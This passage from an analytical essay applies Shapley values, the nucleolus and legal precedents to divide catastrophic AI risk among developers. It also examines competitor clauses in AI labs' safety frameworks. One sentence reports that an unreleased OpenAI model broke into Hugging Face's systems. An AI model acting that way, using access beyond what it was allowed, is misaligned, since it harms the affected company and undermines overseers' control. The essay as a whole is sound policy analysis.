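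They also give an example with two factories, in which the loss equals the square of total emissions. One factory emits 15 units and the other 25, but with due care each would emit 10. The Shapley value divides the whole loss of 1,600 into 600 and 1,000. If it divides only the loss beyond what two careful factories would have caused, the amounts are 300 and 900, and the smaller polluter's share drops from 38% to 25%. As with A, a careful firm would also have emitted much of what the smaller polluter did.

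For AI developers, the due-care figure would be very hard to establish, and the shares depend on it. If the standard were 1% instead of 0.5%, A would become a null player and its weakest-link share would fall to zero. Lando and Schweizer note that a court that cannot tell how much harm careful conduct would have caused may use no activity as the baseline instead. An analyst of AI risk may have to do the same, and should then say that the shares include some risk that is nobody's fault.

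### When somebody else would take the developer's place

If an equally risky firm would replace any developer that left, every developer is a null player with a share of zero, as in the game of X and Y. This is an unconvincing account of who is responsible for the danger, because all three developers could offer the same excuse while the 6% risk remained.

The excuse works only if the replacement is left out of the game. Suppose that D, an exact copy of C, already operates. C's exit would not lower the total, because D would remain. But D is now a player, and the shares are 0.25 for A, 0.58 for B, and 2.58 each for C and D. The two most dangerous firms together carry 5.17 of the 6 points, and the presence of one does not reduce the other's share to zero. A firm waiting to enter causes no harm yet, so it is harder to justify giving it a share. Even so, an analyst who uses that firm to reduce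 C's share to zero should explain where the responsibility has gone.

A replacement may also carry some risk, but less than the developer it replaces. If equally risky firms would replace A and B, but C's replacement would carry a 4% risk instead of 6%, there are 2 percentage points to divide, and C gets both.

A developer's exit can increase total risk. In the earlier example with user numbers, C's risk per user was about twenty times A's. If A closed and all its 100 million users moved to C, the any-failure total would rise from 8.80% to about 25%. A's addition to the coalition of B and C is then negative, and if that effect is large enough, A's Shapley share is negative too. Negative shares are normal in finance, where some holdings offset the risk of others. In one test by Hagan and colleagues, 3 of 25 simulated risk factors had negative shares. For an AI company, though, the result depends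 entirely on where its users would go, and the company has a strong incentive to make pessimistic assumptions about its competitors.

### Orders that never happened

C could object that the six orders are hypothetical. If A and B were already operating when C entered the market, C added only 4 points and could argue that it shouldn't be held responsible for 4.83.

The Shapley value can be calculated without the orders. Lando and Schweizer describe it as an average over situations that differ in who else is careless. If C is the only careless developer, it adds 6 points. If one other developer is also careless, C adds 5 or 4 points, depending on which one it is, for an average of 4.5. If both others are careless, C adds 4. The average of 6, 4.5 and 4 is 4.83. These situations are also hypothetical, but they are relevant to future risk because A and B could improve their practices next year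 while C does not.

Using the real order of entry would also assign different shares for the same conduct. Under the weakest-link rule, C would carry 6 points if it had entered first and 4 if it had entered last. Yet all three developers operate this year, and their founding dates don't affect this year's danger.

The order of events does matter when one party's act builds on another's. Ferey and Dehez discuss lawsuits in which a second wrongdoer aggravates an existing injury. Their characteristic function assigns no damage to the second wrongdoer alone, and they then average over all the orders as usual. An analyst could treat a developer that builds on another's published model in the same way. The analyst could also change the averaging itself. Garratt, Webber and Willison, in *Using Shapley’s asymmetric power index to measure banks’ contributions to systemic risk*, apply a generalised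 Shapley value in which the order matters.

### Equal treatment of unequal developers

Symmetry requires equal shares only for developers that add the same risk in every situation. Size usually affects risk, so symmetry usually doesn't require a giant developer and a start-up to have equal shares. Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016), in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value*, divided the risk of a whole banking system among its banks and proved that, all else equal, a bank's share grows faster than its size.

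The case is harder when a careful developer with many users carries the same risk as a careless one with few. The Shapley value gives them the same share, which is defensible as an answer about causes. But a judge concerned with fault would want to treat them differently, as would a government concerned with who can afford to pay. Thomson makes a similar point about farmers who share an irrigation ditch but have different amounts of land. He suggests either adding the missing facts to the model or giving the parties unequal weights. The second option leads to the weighted Shapley values in the next section.

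Size also raises the question of what counts as one player. In airport problems, Thomson notes, the players are plane movements, not airlines, so an airline with many flights pays many times. Suppose A runs three separate systems, each with a 1% risk, and all three would fail in the same years. A's total risk is still 1%, but if each system counts as a player, five players split the lowest percentage point of risk, and A's weakest-link share rises from 0.33 to 0.60. The choice hardly matters under the any-failure rule, because there is so little overlap to split. Analysts who use the weakest-link rule should decide whether they are counting companies or systems before they see how each choice changes the shares.

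### Whether additivity has moral force

Additivity is much harder to justify as a requirement of fairness than equal shares for equal contributors. Under additivity, a developer that is careless about both misuse and loss of control can't receive more than the sum of two separate penalties, though a judge might reasonably think it deserves more.

Additivity is convenient, though that is not a moral argument for it. The analyst at the end of the previous section, who thought complete overlap and full independence equally likely, can average the two sets of shares to get 0.65, 1.38 and 5.37 points of the 7.4% total.

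The Shapley value does not depend on assuming additivity. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced the other two axioms with strong monotonicity, which requires that a player's share not fall if what it adds to every coalition rises or stays the same. Young proved that only the Shapley value satisfies these three conditions, so additivity follows from them. Ferey and Dehez prefer Young's axioms for legal cases.

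Strong monotonicity has a clearer moral meaning, because it makes each developer's share depend only on the risk that developer adds. By contrast, dividing the weakest-link total in proportion to individual risks gives A a share of 0.67 points. If B's risk then rises from 2% to 5%, A's share falls to 0.50, even though A adds the same risk to every coalition as before. Under the Shapley value, A's share stays at 0.33.

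Other papers have weakened or replaced additivity. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms need to hold only for games built from parts of the game being analyzed, so nobody has to accept a principle that links AI risk to unrelated disputes. Dubey (1982), in *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees*, derived the value from natural properties of the runway problem alone. Basteck and Huettner (2023) replaced additivity with immunity to manipulation. Applied to risk, this means a group of developers must not be able to lower its combined share by rearranging how the risk is spread among its own subgroups, or by making the group as a whole more dangerous.

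These results answer the complaint about additivity, but they do not make the Shapley value fair for every purpose. When B's risk rises from 2% to 5%, C's share falls from 4.83 to 3.33 points, even though C's own risk has not changed. Strong monotonicity permits this because C now adds only 1 point to a coalition with B, down from 4. The lower share is reasonable if the aim is to describe who causes the risk, since B's risk now overlaps with much more of C's. But if the shares determine what each developer pays, C is rewarded for B's carelessness. For anyone who finds that unacceptable, it is a stronger reason to reject the Shapley value than doubts about additivity.

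## Comparing the result with other ways of dividing

The Shapley value is one of several rules for dividing the 6 percentage points of risk that A, B and C create under the weakest-link rule. The simplest alternative is proportional division, which splits the total in proportion to the developers' individual risks. These risks add up to 9 points, so C bears six ninths of the total, or 4 points, while B bears 1.33 and A bears 0.67. The nucleolus is the division that leaves the worst-treated coalition as well off as possible, then the next worst, and so on. It gives C 4.75 points, B 0.75 and A 0.50.

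The complaint that C gains when B becomes careless also applies to both alternatives. If B's risk rises from 2% to 5%, C's share falls from 4.75 to 3.25 points under the nucleolus and from 4 to 3 under proportional division. The total stays at 6 points as long as C remains the most dangerous, so if B bears more, another developer must bear less.

### Which divisions the core allows

The core is the set of divisions in which no coalition bears more than the risk it would create alone. In the weakest-link game, A can bear at most 1 point and B at most 2. A and B together can also bear at most 2, because without C the total risk would be B's 2%. The shares must add up to 6, so C must bear at least 4.

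The upper limit on C's share comes from the pairs that include C. A and C would create 6 points without B, so together they may bear at most 6, and B's share cannot be negative. A's share cannot be negative for the same reason. C can therefore bear at most the full 6 points, and the core contains divisions with every value for C from 4 to 6.

Thomson calls the equivalent condition for runways "no subsidy". Airlines that pay more than the cost of their own runway are subsidising the others, and would do better to build one for themselves. He concedes that leaving is not always possible, but still finds the comparison useful. Developers cannot threaten to leave for a world without C, so for them the core serves as a test of fairness.

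Thomson's survey includes two more rules that always pass this test. Under one, all developers bear equal shares until some group bears as much risk as it would create alone, and the remaining developers bear the rest. Under the other, every developer gets the same reduction from its individual risk, except that no share may fall below zero. The table compares these rules with the three above and with an equal split. A coalition's saving is the risk it would create alone minus the share it bears, so a division is in the core if no coalition's saving is negative.

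| Rule | A | B | C | C's proportion | Smallest saving of any coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.33 | 0.83 | 4.83 | 81% | 0.33 |
| Nucleolus | 0.50 | 0.75 | 4.75 | 79% | 0.50 |
| Proportional division | 0.67 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 67% | 0 |
| Equal amounts, within the core | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 67% | 0 |
| Equal reductions | 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 83% | 0 |
| Equal split | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 33% | −2.00 |

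The Shapley value lies in the core of every runway game. It averages the divisions produced by every order of arrival. Each of these is at a corner of the core, and any average of divisions in the core is also in the core. Proportional division can fall outside the core. In the running example it is on the boundary, because A and B together bear exactly the 2 points they would create alone. If B's risk were 1.5% instead of 2%, it would fall outside, because A and B would together bear 1.76 points but would create only 1.5 without C. Thomson's remedy is to stop increasing a group's shares once they add up to the risk the group would create alone. A would then bear 0.6 points, B 0.9 and C the remaining 4.5.

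The choice of rule matters much less when failures are independent. Under the any-failure rule, every division in the core gives C between 5.82 and 6 points, B between 1.86 and 2, and A between 0.92 and 1. The Shapley value and the nucleolus agree to two decimal places and give C 5.91 points, while proportional division gives C 5.87. Disagreement about which rule to use is therefore mostly about who should answer for the years in which several developers would have failed.

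The core can also be empty. If the attack that needs both A's and C's models is possible, the any-failure total rises to 11.5 points. In the core, A, B and C may bear at most 1, 2 and 6 points, so 2.5 points cannot be assigned. The Shapley value still divides the whole total, but A's share of 2.34 points is more than twice the risk it would create alone. Whether that is unfair depends on whether A should answer for what others can do with its model.

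### The nucleolus step by step

To find the nucleolus, an analyst makes the smallest saving as large as possible, then the next smallest, and continues until only one division is left. In the weakest-link game this takes three steps:

1. **Fix A's share.** If A bears *a* points, A saves 1 − *a*. B and C together bear 6 − *a*, against the 6 points they would create without A, so they save *a*. The smaller of these two savings is largest when both are 0.5, so A bears 0.5.
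2. **Fix B's share.** If B bears *b* points, A and C together save *b*. A and B together save 2 − 0.5 − *b*. These savings are equal when *b* is 0.75.
3. **Give C the rest.** C bears 4.75 points. B alone and C alone each save 1.25, so neither limits the result.

Sonmez (2014), in *Population-Monotonicity of the Nucleolus on a Class of Public Good Problems*, gives a formula for runway games of any size. With the developers numbered from the least to the most risky, the shares are:

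x₁ = min(p₁/2, p₂/3, …, pₙ₋₁/n)

x₂ = min((p₂ − x₁)/2, (p₃ − x₁)/3, …, (pₙ₋₁ − x₁)/(n − 1))

The pattern continues through the second-riskiest developer, and the riskiest bears the rest. For A, the formula takes the smaller of 1/2 and 2/3.

Sonmez also proved that in these games no existing player's share rises when another player joins. If D, the exact copy of C, enters the market, A and B still bear 0.5 and 0.75 points under the nucleolus, while C and D bear 2.38 each. Under the Shapley value, A's and B's shares would fall along with C's.

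The nucleolus suits a negotiation because no other division gives the least satisfied group more reason to accept. Suppose the three developers were setting up a voluntary safety fund that any of them could refuse to join. B and C together would save 0.50 points by including A under the nucleolus, but only 0.33 under the Shapley value. The larger saving is a reason to expect agreement, but it does not show that A caused half a point of the risk.

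### Weights for misconduct

A weighted Shapley value can assign unequal shares to developers that contribute equally. In a runway game, the users of each segment split its cost in proportion to their weights instead of equally. Suppose a regulator judges C three times as blameworthy as A or B and sets the weights accordingly. A and B each bear 0.2 of the first point of risk, and C bears 0.6. B bears 0.25 of the second point and C bears 0.75. C alone bears the last 4 points. The total shares are 0.20 for A, 0.45 for B and 5.35 for C.

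Even an extreme weight cannot move C's share outside the core. C bears 4 points with no weight, because neither A nor B reaches the top layer, and 6 points with all the weight. A regulator should also check that the weights cover something the risk estimates don't already include. C's 6% risk may already reflect its poor precautions, and a higher weight for the same precautions would count them twice. Hiding test results from the public would be a better reason for extra weight, if it had not already raised the estimate of C's risk.

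In their work on joint liability, Dehez and Ferey also work backward from a judgment to the weights it implies. Doing the same for the rules in the table helps to compare them. The ordinary Shapley value gives A, B and C equal weights. The nucleolus corresponds to weights of 2, 1 and 1, as if A were twice as much at fault as either of the others. Proportional division corresponds to weights of 2, 1 and 0.

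C's zero weight is hard to defend as an account of causes. If failures overlap fully, C would cause a catastrophe in 60 of every 1,000 years, and in 20 of those 60, at least one other developer would cause it too. Proportional division assigns all 20 to A and B, so C is held responsible only for the 40 years in which it alone would fail. For these figures, the rule therefore gives the most dangerous developer the smallest share the core permits, even though it sounds neutral.

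### Wrongdoers who act in sequence

Courts use something close to weights when one wrongdoer makes another's damage worse. Ferey and Dehez examine an English case from 2001, *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, who worked for the bank and had a leg weakened by childhood polio, fell on its badly maintained forecourt. Doctors at a hospital trust later negligently advised her to have the leg amputated above the knee. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and then sought a contribution from the trust.

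The Court of Appeal separated the damages into £53,945 for the fall and £112,008 for the amputation. The bank alone was liable for the fall. The doctors were much more to blame for the amputation, but they would never have treated her without the fall, so the court assigned 25% of the responsibility for it to the bank and 75% to the trust. In total, the bank bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006.

In the corresponding game, the bank alone would have caused £53,945 of damage, the trust alone nothing, and both together £165,953. With weights of 25% and 75%, the weighted Shapley value gives exactly the court's figures. With equal weights, the bank would have borne £109,949. The court reached its percentages by judging responsibility, and Ferey and Dehez interpreted the result using game theory.

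The American Law Institute recommends the same two steps in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. The jury first divides the damage into parts by causation, then assigns percentages of responsibility for each part. In one of its examples, a negligent driver hits a guardrail, a defective latch lets the car door open, and a passenger is thrown out. The driver alone pays for the injuries the passenger would have suffered if the door had stayed shut. The driver and the car's manufacturer share the cost of the additional injuries.

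The *Restatement* warns against skipping the first step, because a party might then pay for damage it did not cause. If the court in *Webb* had applied its 25% and 75% to the whole sum, the trust would have owed £124,465, although the amputation accounted for only £112,008. An analyst who applies blame percentages directly to the 6 points of AI risk can make the same mistake. If A's percentage were 20%, A would bear 1.2 points, more than it would create alone.

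The core is defined differently in these cases. Ferey and Dehez require each group of wrongdoers to pay *at least* the damage it would have caused alone, whereas in the weakest-link game a group bears at most the risk it would create alone. The conditions differ because successive wrongdoers together do more damage than the sum of what each would have done alone, while developers with overlapping failures create less risk together than the sum of their separate risks. No division satisfies the legal version when two fires would each have destroyed the same house. With the attack that needs both A's and C's models, no division satisfies either version. Under the legal version, B would have to bear at least 2 points and the other two together at least 9.7, which is more than the total of 11.5.

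An example with three successive wrongdoers shows why Ferey and Dehez prefer the Shapley value to the nucleolus. Suppose the wrongdoers add damage of 30, 20 and 60, in that order. All three are causes of the last 60, so the Shapley value splits it equally among them. The first two split the 20, and the first pays the 30 alone. In total, the three pay 60, 30 and 20. Under the nucleolus, they would pay 56.7, 26.7 and 26.7.

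If the second wrongdoer had added only 8 instead of 20, the third would still pay 20 under the Shapley value, but the third's payment under the nucleolus would drop to 22.7, even though the third did the same thing in both cases. Ferey and Dehez object that a wrongdoer's payment should not depend on damage that others did earlier. They prove that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this condition, adds up to the total, and gives a wrongdoer who adds no immediate damage the same share as the next one in the sequence.

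A fair division may still give poor incentives. According to Ferey and Dehez, the best incentives can require the first wrongdoer to be liable for the whole damage and the second for all the damage it added. In *Webb*, those amounts would total £277,961, far more than the victim lost. Ferey and Dehez suggest a compromise in which the court picks the division in the core that gives the best incentives. For developers, this compromise would leave C's charge between 4 and 6 points.

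### Cartel damages and market shares

European competition law has a similar problem when companies secretly agree to raise prices. The members of such a cartel are jointly and severally liable to their customers. A 2014 EU directive requires the contributions they then claim from one another to reflect each member's "relative responsibility for the harm caused", but does not say how to measure it. In *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, Napel and Welter propose measuring it with the Shapley value.

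Their characteristic function gives the overcharge that, if only some of the firms had colluded, a particular customer would have paid. A single firm cannot form a cartel, so its value is zero. In a two-firm cartel, either firm could have prevented the overcharge by refusing to take part, so the two bear equal shares, however different their sizes. An attack that requires two developers' models has a similar structure.

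When three or more firms are identical except that their products differ, they can still bear unequal shares of the harm to one customer, because the firm that sold to the customer affects the price more than its rivals do. In Napel and Welter's model with linear demand and *n* such firms, the seller's share lies between 1/*n* and one half. It is close to 1/*n* when the products are near substitutes and close to one half when they are very different.

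For example, if three identical firms' sales each respond twice as strongly to the firm's own price as to both rivals' prices together, Napel and Welter's formula assigns 42% of a customer's damages to the firm that sold to that customer and 29% to each of the others. Dividing by market share would assign a third to each. The differences cancel out if every customer sues, because each firm is then the seller in some claims and a rival in the others, but they remain if only some customers sue.

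The seller can also bear a smaller share of the damages than each of the other cartel members. In another example, two firms compete closely and the third is a more distant rival. When a customer of the third firm claims damages, that firm bears 29.8% and the close competitors bear 35.1% each. Its share is smaller because collusion between the close competitors raised prices so much that the third firm would have charged considerably more even if it had stayed outside the cartel.

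Napel and Welter also tested whether simpler figures could replace the Shapley calculation. They simulated markets with four firms that differed in size, costs or how customers responded to prices, and assumed that every customer received compensation. They compared the Shapley payments with equal division and with division by sales, revenue or profit. None of these alternatives was reliably close to the Shapley payments. Division by cartel profits was the worst when the firms differed in market size, but the best when some competed more intensely than others.

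The same caution applies to dividing AI risk by number of users. In the earlier example, A had 100 million users and C had 30 million. Dividing responsibility between them by users would give A 77% of it, although A's total yearly risk was 1% and C's was 6%.

The Shapley value requires much more information, because someone has to estimate the overcharge for every possible smaller cartel. Napel and Welter quote a practitioner who thinks the necessary data will be extremely hard or impossible to get in almost all real cases, but they reply that rough estimates may be enough. In a companion paper, they only sorted the smaller cartels into those that could sustain a significant overcharge and those that could not, and this worked surprisingly well. They also allow for unequal weights if one firm led the cartel or if the law exempts a firm that reported it.

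### Risk shared by banks

Banking is closer to AI safety in that supervisors want to divide a risk before it causes harm. In *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010) calculate the extreme losses of a banking system and divide them among its banks. They use two measures, expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst 0.2% of cases) and value-at-risk (the loss that the system exceeds in only 0.1% of cases). To build the characteristic function, they calculate the chosen measure for every subset of the banks.

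The calculation needs four kinds of data: each bank's size, its probability of default, the fraction of its liabilities lost if it defaults, and the likelihood that banks default together. Analysts usually estimate that likelihood from the prices of banks' shares and debt. There are no comparable market prices for estimating the chance that two AI developers fail together. The banking model also leaves out loans between banks, through which one failure can cause another.

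One result is evidence against dividing risk by size. In a system of three big banks and 25 small ones, where a big bank was about five times as large as a small one, a big bank's share of the risk was about 18 times a small bank's. Extreme losses are more likely to include the failure of a big bank, even when all the banks are equally likely to fail.

Tarashev and colleagues also show how two reasonable measures can rank the same banks differently. One is a bank's contribution, which is how much it adds to the extreme losses of every possible group of banks. The other is its participation, which is the loss expected from that bank when the whole system is in crisis. Both are Shapley values, but of different characteristic functions.

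The clearest example has ten banks, all equally likely to default. Five small banks each make up 7% of the system, and five large ones each make up 13%. When defaults are moderately correlated, the system's value-at-risk is 14.3 cents per dollar, which is exactly the loss if two large banks fail. The participation measure therefore attributes all the risk to the large banks, while the contribution measure attributes 34% of it to the small ones.

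With a higher correlation, the value-at-risk rises to 15.4 cents, which is the loss from four small banks. The participation shares reverse completely, so the small banks now account for all of the risk. The contribution shares barely change, and the large banks still account for 72%. Such a sharp reversal depends on fixed losses and on a measure based on a single level of loss, but Tarashev and colleagues report that the two methods still differ when losses vary.

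Expected shortfall can also change the order. In a system of four equally large banks, one was the most likely to fail but was little exposed to shocks that hit the others. Another was the least likely to fail but was the most exposed to common shocks. By contribution, the first bank accounted for 20% of the risk and the second for 27%, but by participation, the figures were 26% and 25%. A developer with unusual methods and a high individual risk could be in the first bank's position, and a careful developer that relies on the industry's standard safeguards could be in the second's.

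According to Tarashev and colleagues, a supervisor who wants to limit each bank's effect on the system should use contribution, while an insurer against system-wide crises should base its premiums on participation. Other measures, such as CoVaR, do not divide up the system's risk. CoVaR measures extreme losses given that a particular bank or group is in distress, and the banks' figures do not add up to the system's total. *Multivariate Markov-Switching models and tail risk interdependence* (Bernardi, Maruotti and Petrella, 2018) applied the Shapley value to measures of this type so that the shares would add up. For five large US banks, both the shares and their order changed dramatically during financial crises. A ranking of AI developers made in a calm year might likewise be wrong in a crisis.

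### Matching the rule to the purpose

The Shapley value has the strongest case for describing who causes a risk, because it splits overlapping failures equally and ignores everything except what each developer adds. Weights are appropriate if the shares decide who pays and some developers behaved worse than others, as long as whoever sets the weights gives separate reasons for them. The nucleolus fits a voluntary agreement that any group of developers could reject. Proportional division is useful as a provisional charge when nobody knows how far the failures overlap, since it needs only the individual risks and the total, and it is almost right if the failures turn out to be nearly independent.

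Courts and public bodies already use some of these methods, though rarely under these names. Thomson reports that the equal split of each segment, familiar from runways, is also standard for irrigation ditches. *Webb* and the *Restatement* divide damages by causation and then by responsibility. In an introduction to a reissue of Ferey and Dehez's paper, Bruno Deffains says French law considers both the seriousness of each party's fault and the party's causal role. If nobody was at fault, only the causal role counts, and the parties pay equal shares when a court cannot establish that role.

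Deffains also describes American cases in which courts divided liability by market share because nobody could tell which of many manufacturers of an identical harmful product had injured the victim. He doubts that this proportional division encourages the right amount of prevention.

There is less evidence that officials calculate Shapley values deliberately. Napel and Welter recommend them to courts but cite no judgment that used one. *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) illustrates the method on a sample of large international banks. The three economists worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but their 2011 conference slides, *Allocating systemic risk across institutions*, present the method as a proposal. The slides also carry a disclaimer that the views are not necessarily those of the Bank or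 of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision.

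## When each developer counts only the risk it adds

The leave-one-out share is the fall in total risk if one developer disappears and the others stay as they are. If N stands for all the developers together, the share of developer i is:

Lᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

A developer's leave-one-out share is the risk it adds when it arrives last, so it is one of the figures used to calculate the Shapley value. An analyst can compute it without knowing the risk of every coalition. If A is thinking of closing and is sure that B and C will carry on exactly as before, A's share is the amount by which total risk would fall. It is a poor measure of responsibility because it omits harm that either of two developers would have caused alone.

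### Shares that do not add up

Under the weakest-link rule, removing either A or B alone leaves the total risk at 6%, so each has a share of zero. Removing C lowers the total to B's 2%, so C's share is 4 points. No developer counts the remaining 2 points, because in 20 of every 1,000 years C and at least one other developer would each cause a catastrophe, so removing any one developer would not prevent it.

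If B becomes as dangerous as C, at 6%, every leave-one-out share is zero, although the world still faces a 6% risk every year. C's share falls from 4 points to zero even though C has not changed. Scaling the shares up cannot make them match the total, because they are all zero. The Shapley shares are 0.33 points for A and 2.83 each for B and C. Removing B and C together would lower the total from 6% to 1%, so a regulator with power over both firms should consider their joint contribution of 5 points.

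Leave-one-out shares can also add up to more than the total, as the last row of this table shows. All figures are percentage points, and the sums use unrounded shares.

| Case | Total risk | A | B | C | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 6.00 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Weakest-link, with B at 6% | 6.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any-failure | 8.80 | 0.92 | 1.86 | 5.82 | 8.60 |
| Any-failure, plus the attack that needs A's and C's models | 11.54 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 8.56 | 14.02 |

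Under the any-failure rule, the developers' shares add up to only 0.20 points less than the total risk, because independent failures rarely coincide. When an attack needs both A's and C's models, removing either developer prevents it, so its full risk counts towards both shares.

### Adding little to a near certainty

Leave-one-out shares are most misleading when the danger is greatest. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Whichever system comes first has a 90% chance of being misaligned and killing everyone. If the first system is aligned, it stops any dangerous successor, so only the first one matters. With n developers, the risk is:

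R = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

One developer alone creates a risk of 72%. A second raises it to 86.4% and a third to 89.28%. The third adds only 2.88 points, because there was already a 96% chance that at least one of the other two would build superintelligence.

The three developers are identical, so each can truthfully describe itself as the third. Their leave-one-out shares add up to 8.64 points, which leaves 80.64 points unassigned. An equal division, which is also the Shapley value here, gives each developer 29.76 points, the average of 72, 14.4 and 2.88.

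Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A developer that quit alone would lower the risk by 2.88 percentage points. If a second followed, the risk would fall by another 14.4 points, and if the last one quit, by another 72. Most of the benefit comes from the last departure, so anyone who considers one departure at a time will see little of it. Although 2.88 points is small compared with the other 86.4, it is still about a one in 35 chance of killing everyone.

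When the risks are low, the risk that the third developer adds nearly equals an equal share of the total. If each developer had a 5% chance of building superintelligence instead of 80%, the third would add 4.06 percentage points, and an equal share would be 4.28. A developer can therefore claim to add very little only when the total risk is already very high.

### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

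AI companies make a similar calculation in their safety frameworks when they assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated alternative. Williams and colleagues list possible alternatives, including human performance, the AI models of 2023, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure but have doubts about using competitors' models as the baseline. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks, and at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to that baseline explicitly or implicitly.

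A leave-one-out share removes the developer, whereas a company using one of these clauses usually considers what would happen if it weakened its safeguards. Both assume everyone else behaves the same.

Meta's framework of February 2025 comes closest to a pure leave-one-out test. It says a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that model. Read literally, this means that neither of two equally dangerous models would reach the threshold, just as B and C both get a share of zero when each carries 6%. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

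The marginal risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information that supports this claim.

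That clause may not last. OpenAI is rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds to classify a new model.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that adopting its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but it may still lower a model's security level if publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security. It argues that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

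Regulators have not settled whether such comparisons are acceptable. Williams and colleagues think the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI permits them for security when the comparison is with openly released models, but find it less clear on other safety measures. They note that such comparisons are unusual in other industries. An airline, for example, would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

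### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, said it could loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause. If a competitor passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

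Williams and Freund explain that the February 2026 revision changed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to commit to strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors fell short. It now makes weaker commitments and will go further if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The revision did not lower any safeguards already in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it:

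- If Anthropic alone has or will soon have such a model, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety, and will delay until it does.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

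None of these covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is A's situation with C. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to do so.

In such a race, Anthropic could justify going ahead with what it calls a marginal risk analysis, an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If it considers the industry's absolute risk high and relies partly on this argument, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

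Two further rules limit the argument. Anthropic must acknowledge when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. And if the analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

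If A followed this policy, it would have to discuss the 1% risk it creates alongside the zero it adds, which is far more informative than the zero alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does make absolute claims, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. But in an arrangement Williams and Freund call "grading its own homework", Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether the comparison played a major role, and outside review is automatic only if a report covers highly capable models and its public version leaves out important information.

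### How the clauses could raise the risk

The companies' main reason for these clauses is that strict safeguards at one developer achieve little if another developer's equally capable model lacks them. Cost may be another reason, since OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. No framework mentions competitive disadvantage, but Williams and colleagues suspect it matters. They also point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

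The companies' reasoning is correct if the weakest-link rule holds, which depends on the conditions covered earlier. Williams and colleagues raise other objections that apply even when it does hold.

A company cannot easily verify how dangerous its rivals are. Before relaxing its own safeguards, it has to establish that a competitor's model has crossed a threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that doing so would not meaningfully raise total risk. Companies struggle to judge the danger of even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections before determining whether the model required them. Competitors may also exaggerate their models' abilities and keep some of their safeguards secret. Joint evaluations and outside tests of refusal rates help, but those rates can change within weeks, as they did in the biology test.

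Misjudging a competitor's risk can raise the expected total risk even when the estimate is right on average. Suppose A believes that C's risk is 6% and lets its own risk rise to the same level, while C's true risk is equally likely to be 4% or 8%. If C's risk is 4%, A has raised the weakest-link total from 4% to 6%, and if it is 8%, A has not changed the total. The expected increase is therefore 1 percentage point, and it grows as A becomes more uncertain about C's risk.

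A second objection is that one defector can lower everybody's standards. If A and B both relax to C's 6%, the any-failure total rises from 8.80% to 16.9%. The weakest-link total stays at 6%, but the world is still worse off because that risk is now much harder to reduce. Before, C could have cut the total to 2% by matching B, but now all three must improve to lower it at all. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the careless developer limits how far its standards can fall, but a company could keep that promise and still fall almost to C's level.

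Events in 2026 only partly support this fear. Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its commitment to pause, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But OpenAI has since strengthened its monitoring, and Anthropic has raised the standards it requires before training its next model.

The third objection is that small increases accumulate. If A, B and C each raise their own risk by half a percentage point four times, no single step adds more than half a point to the total, but the twelve steps together raise the any-failure total from 8.80% to 14.3%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of this "risk creep".

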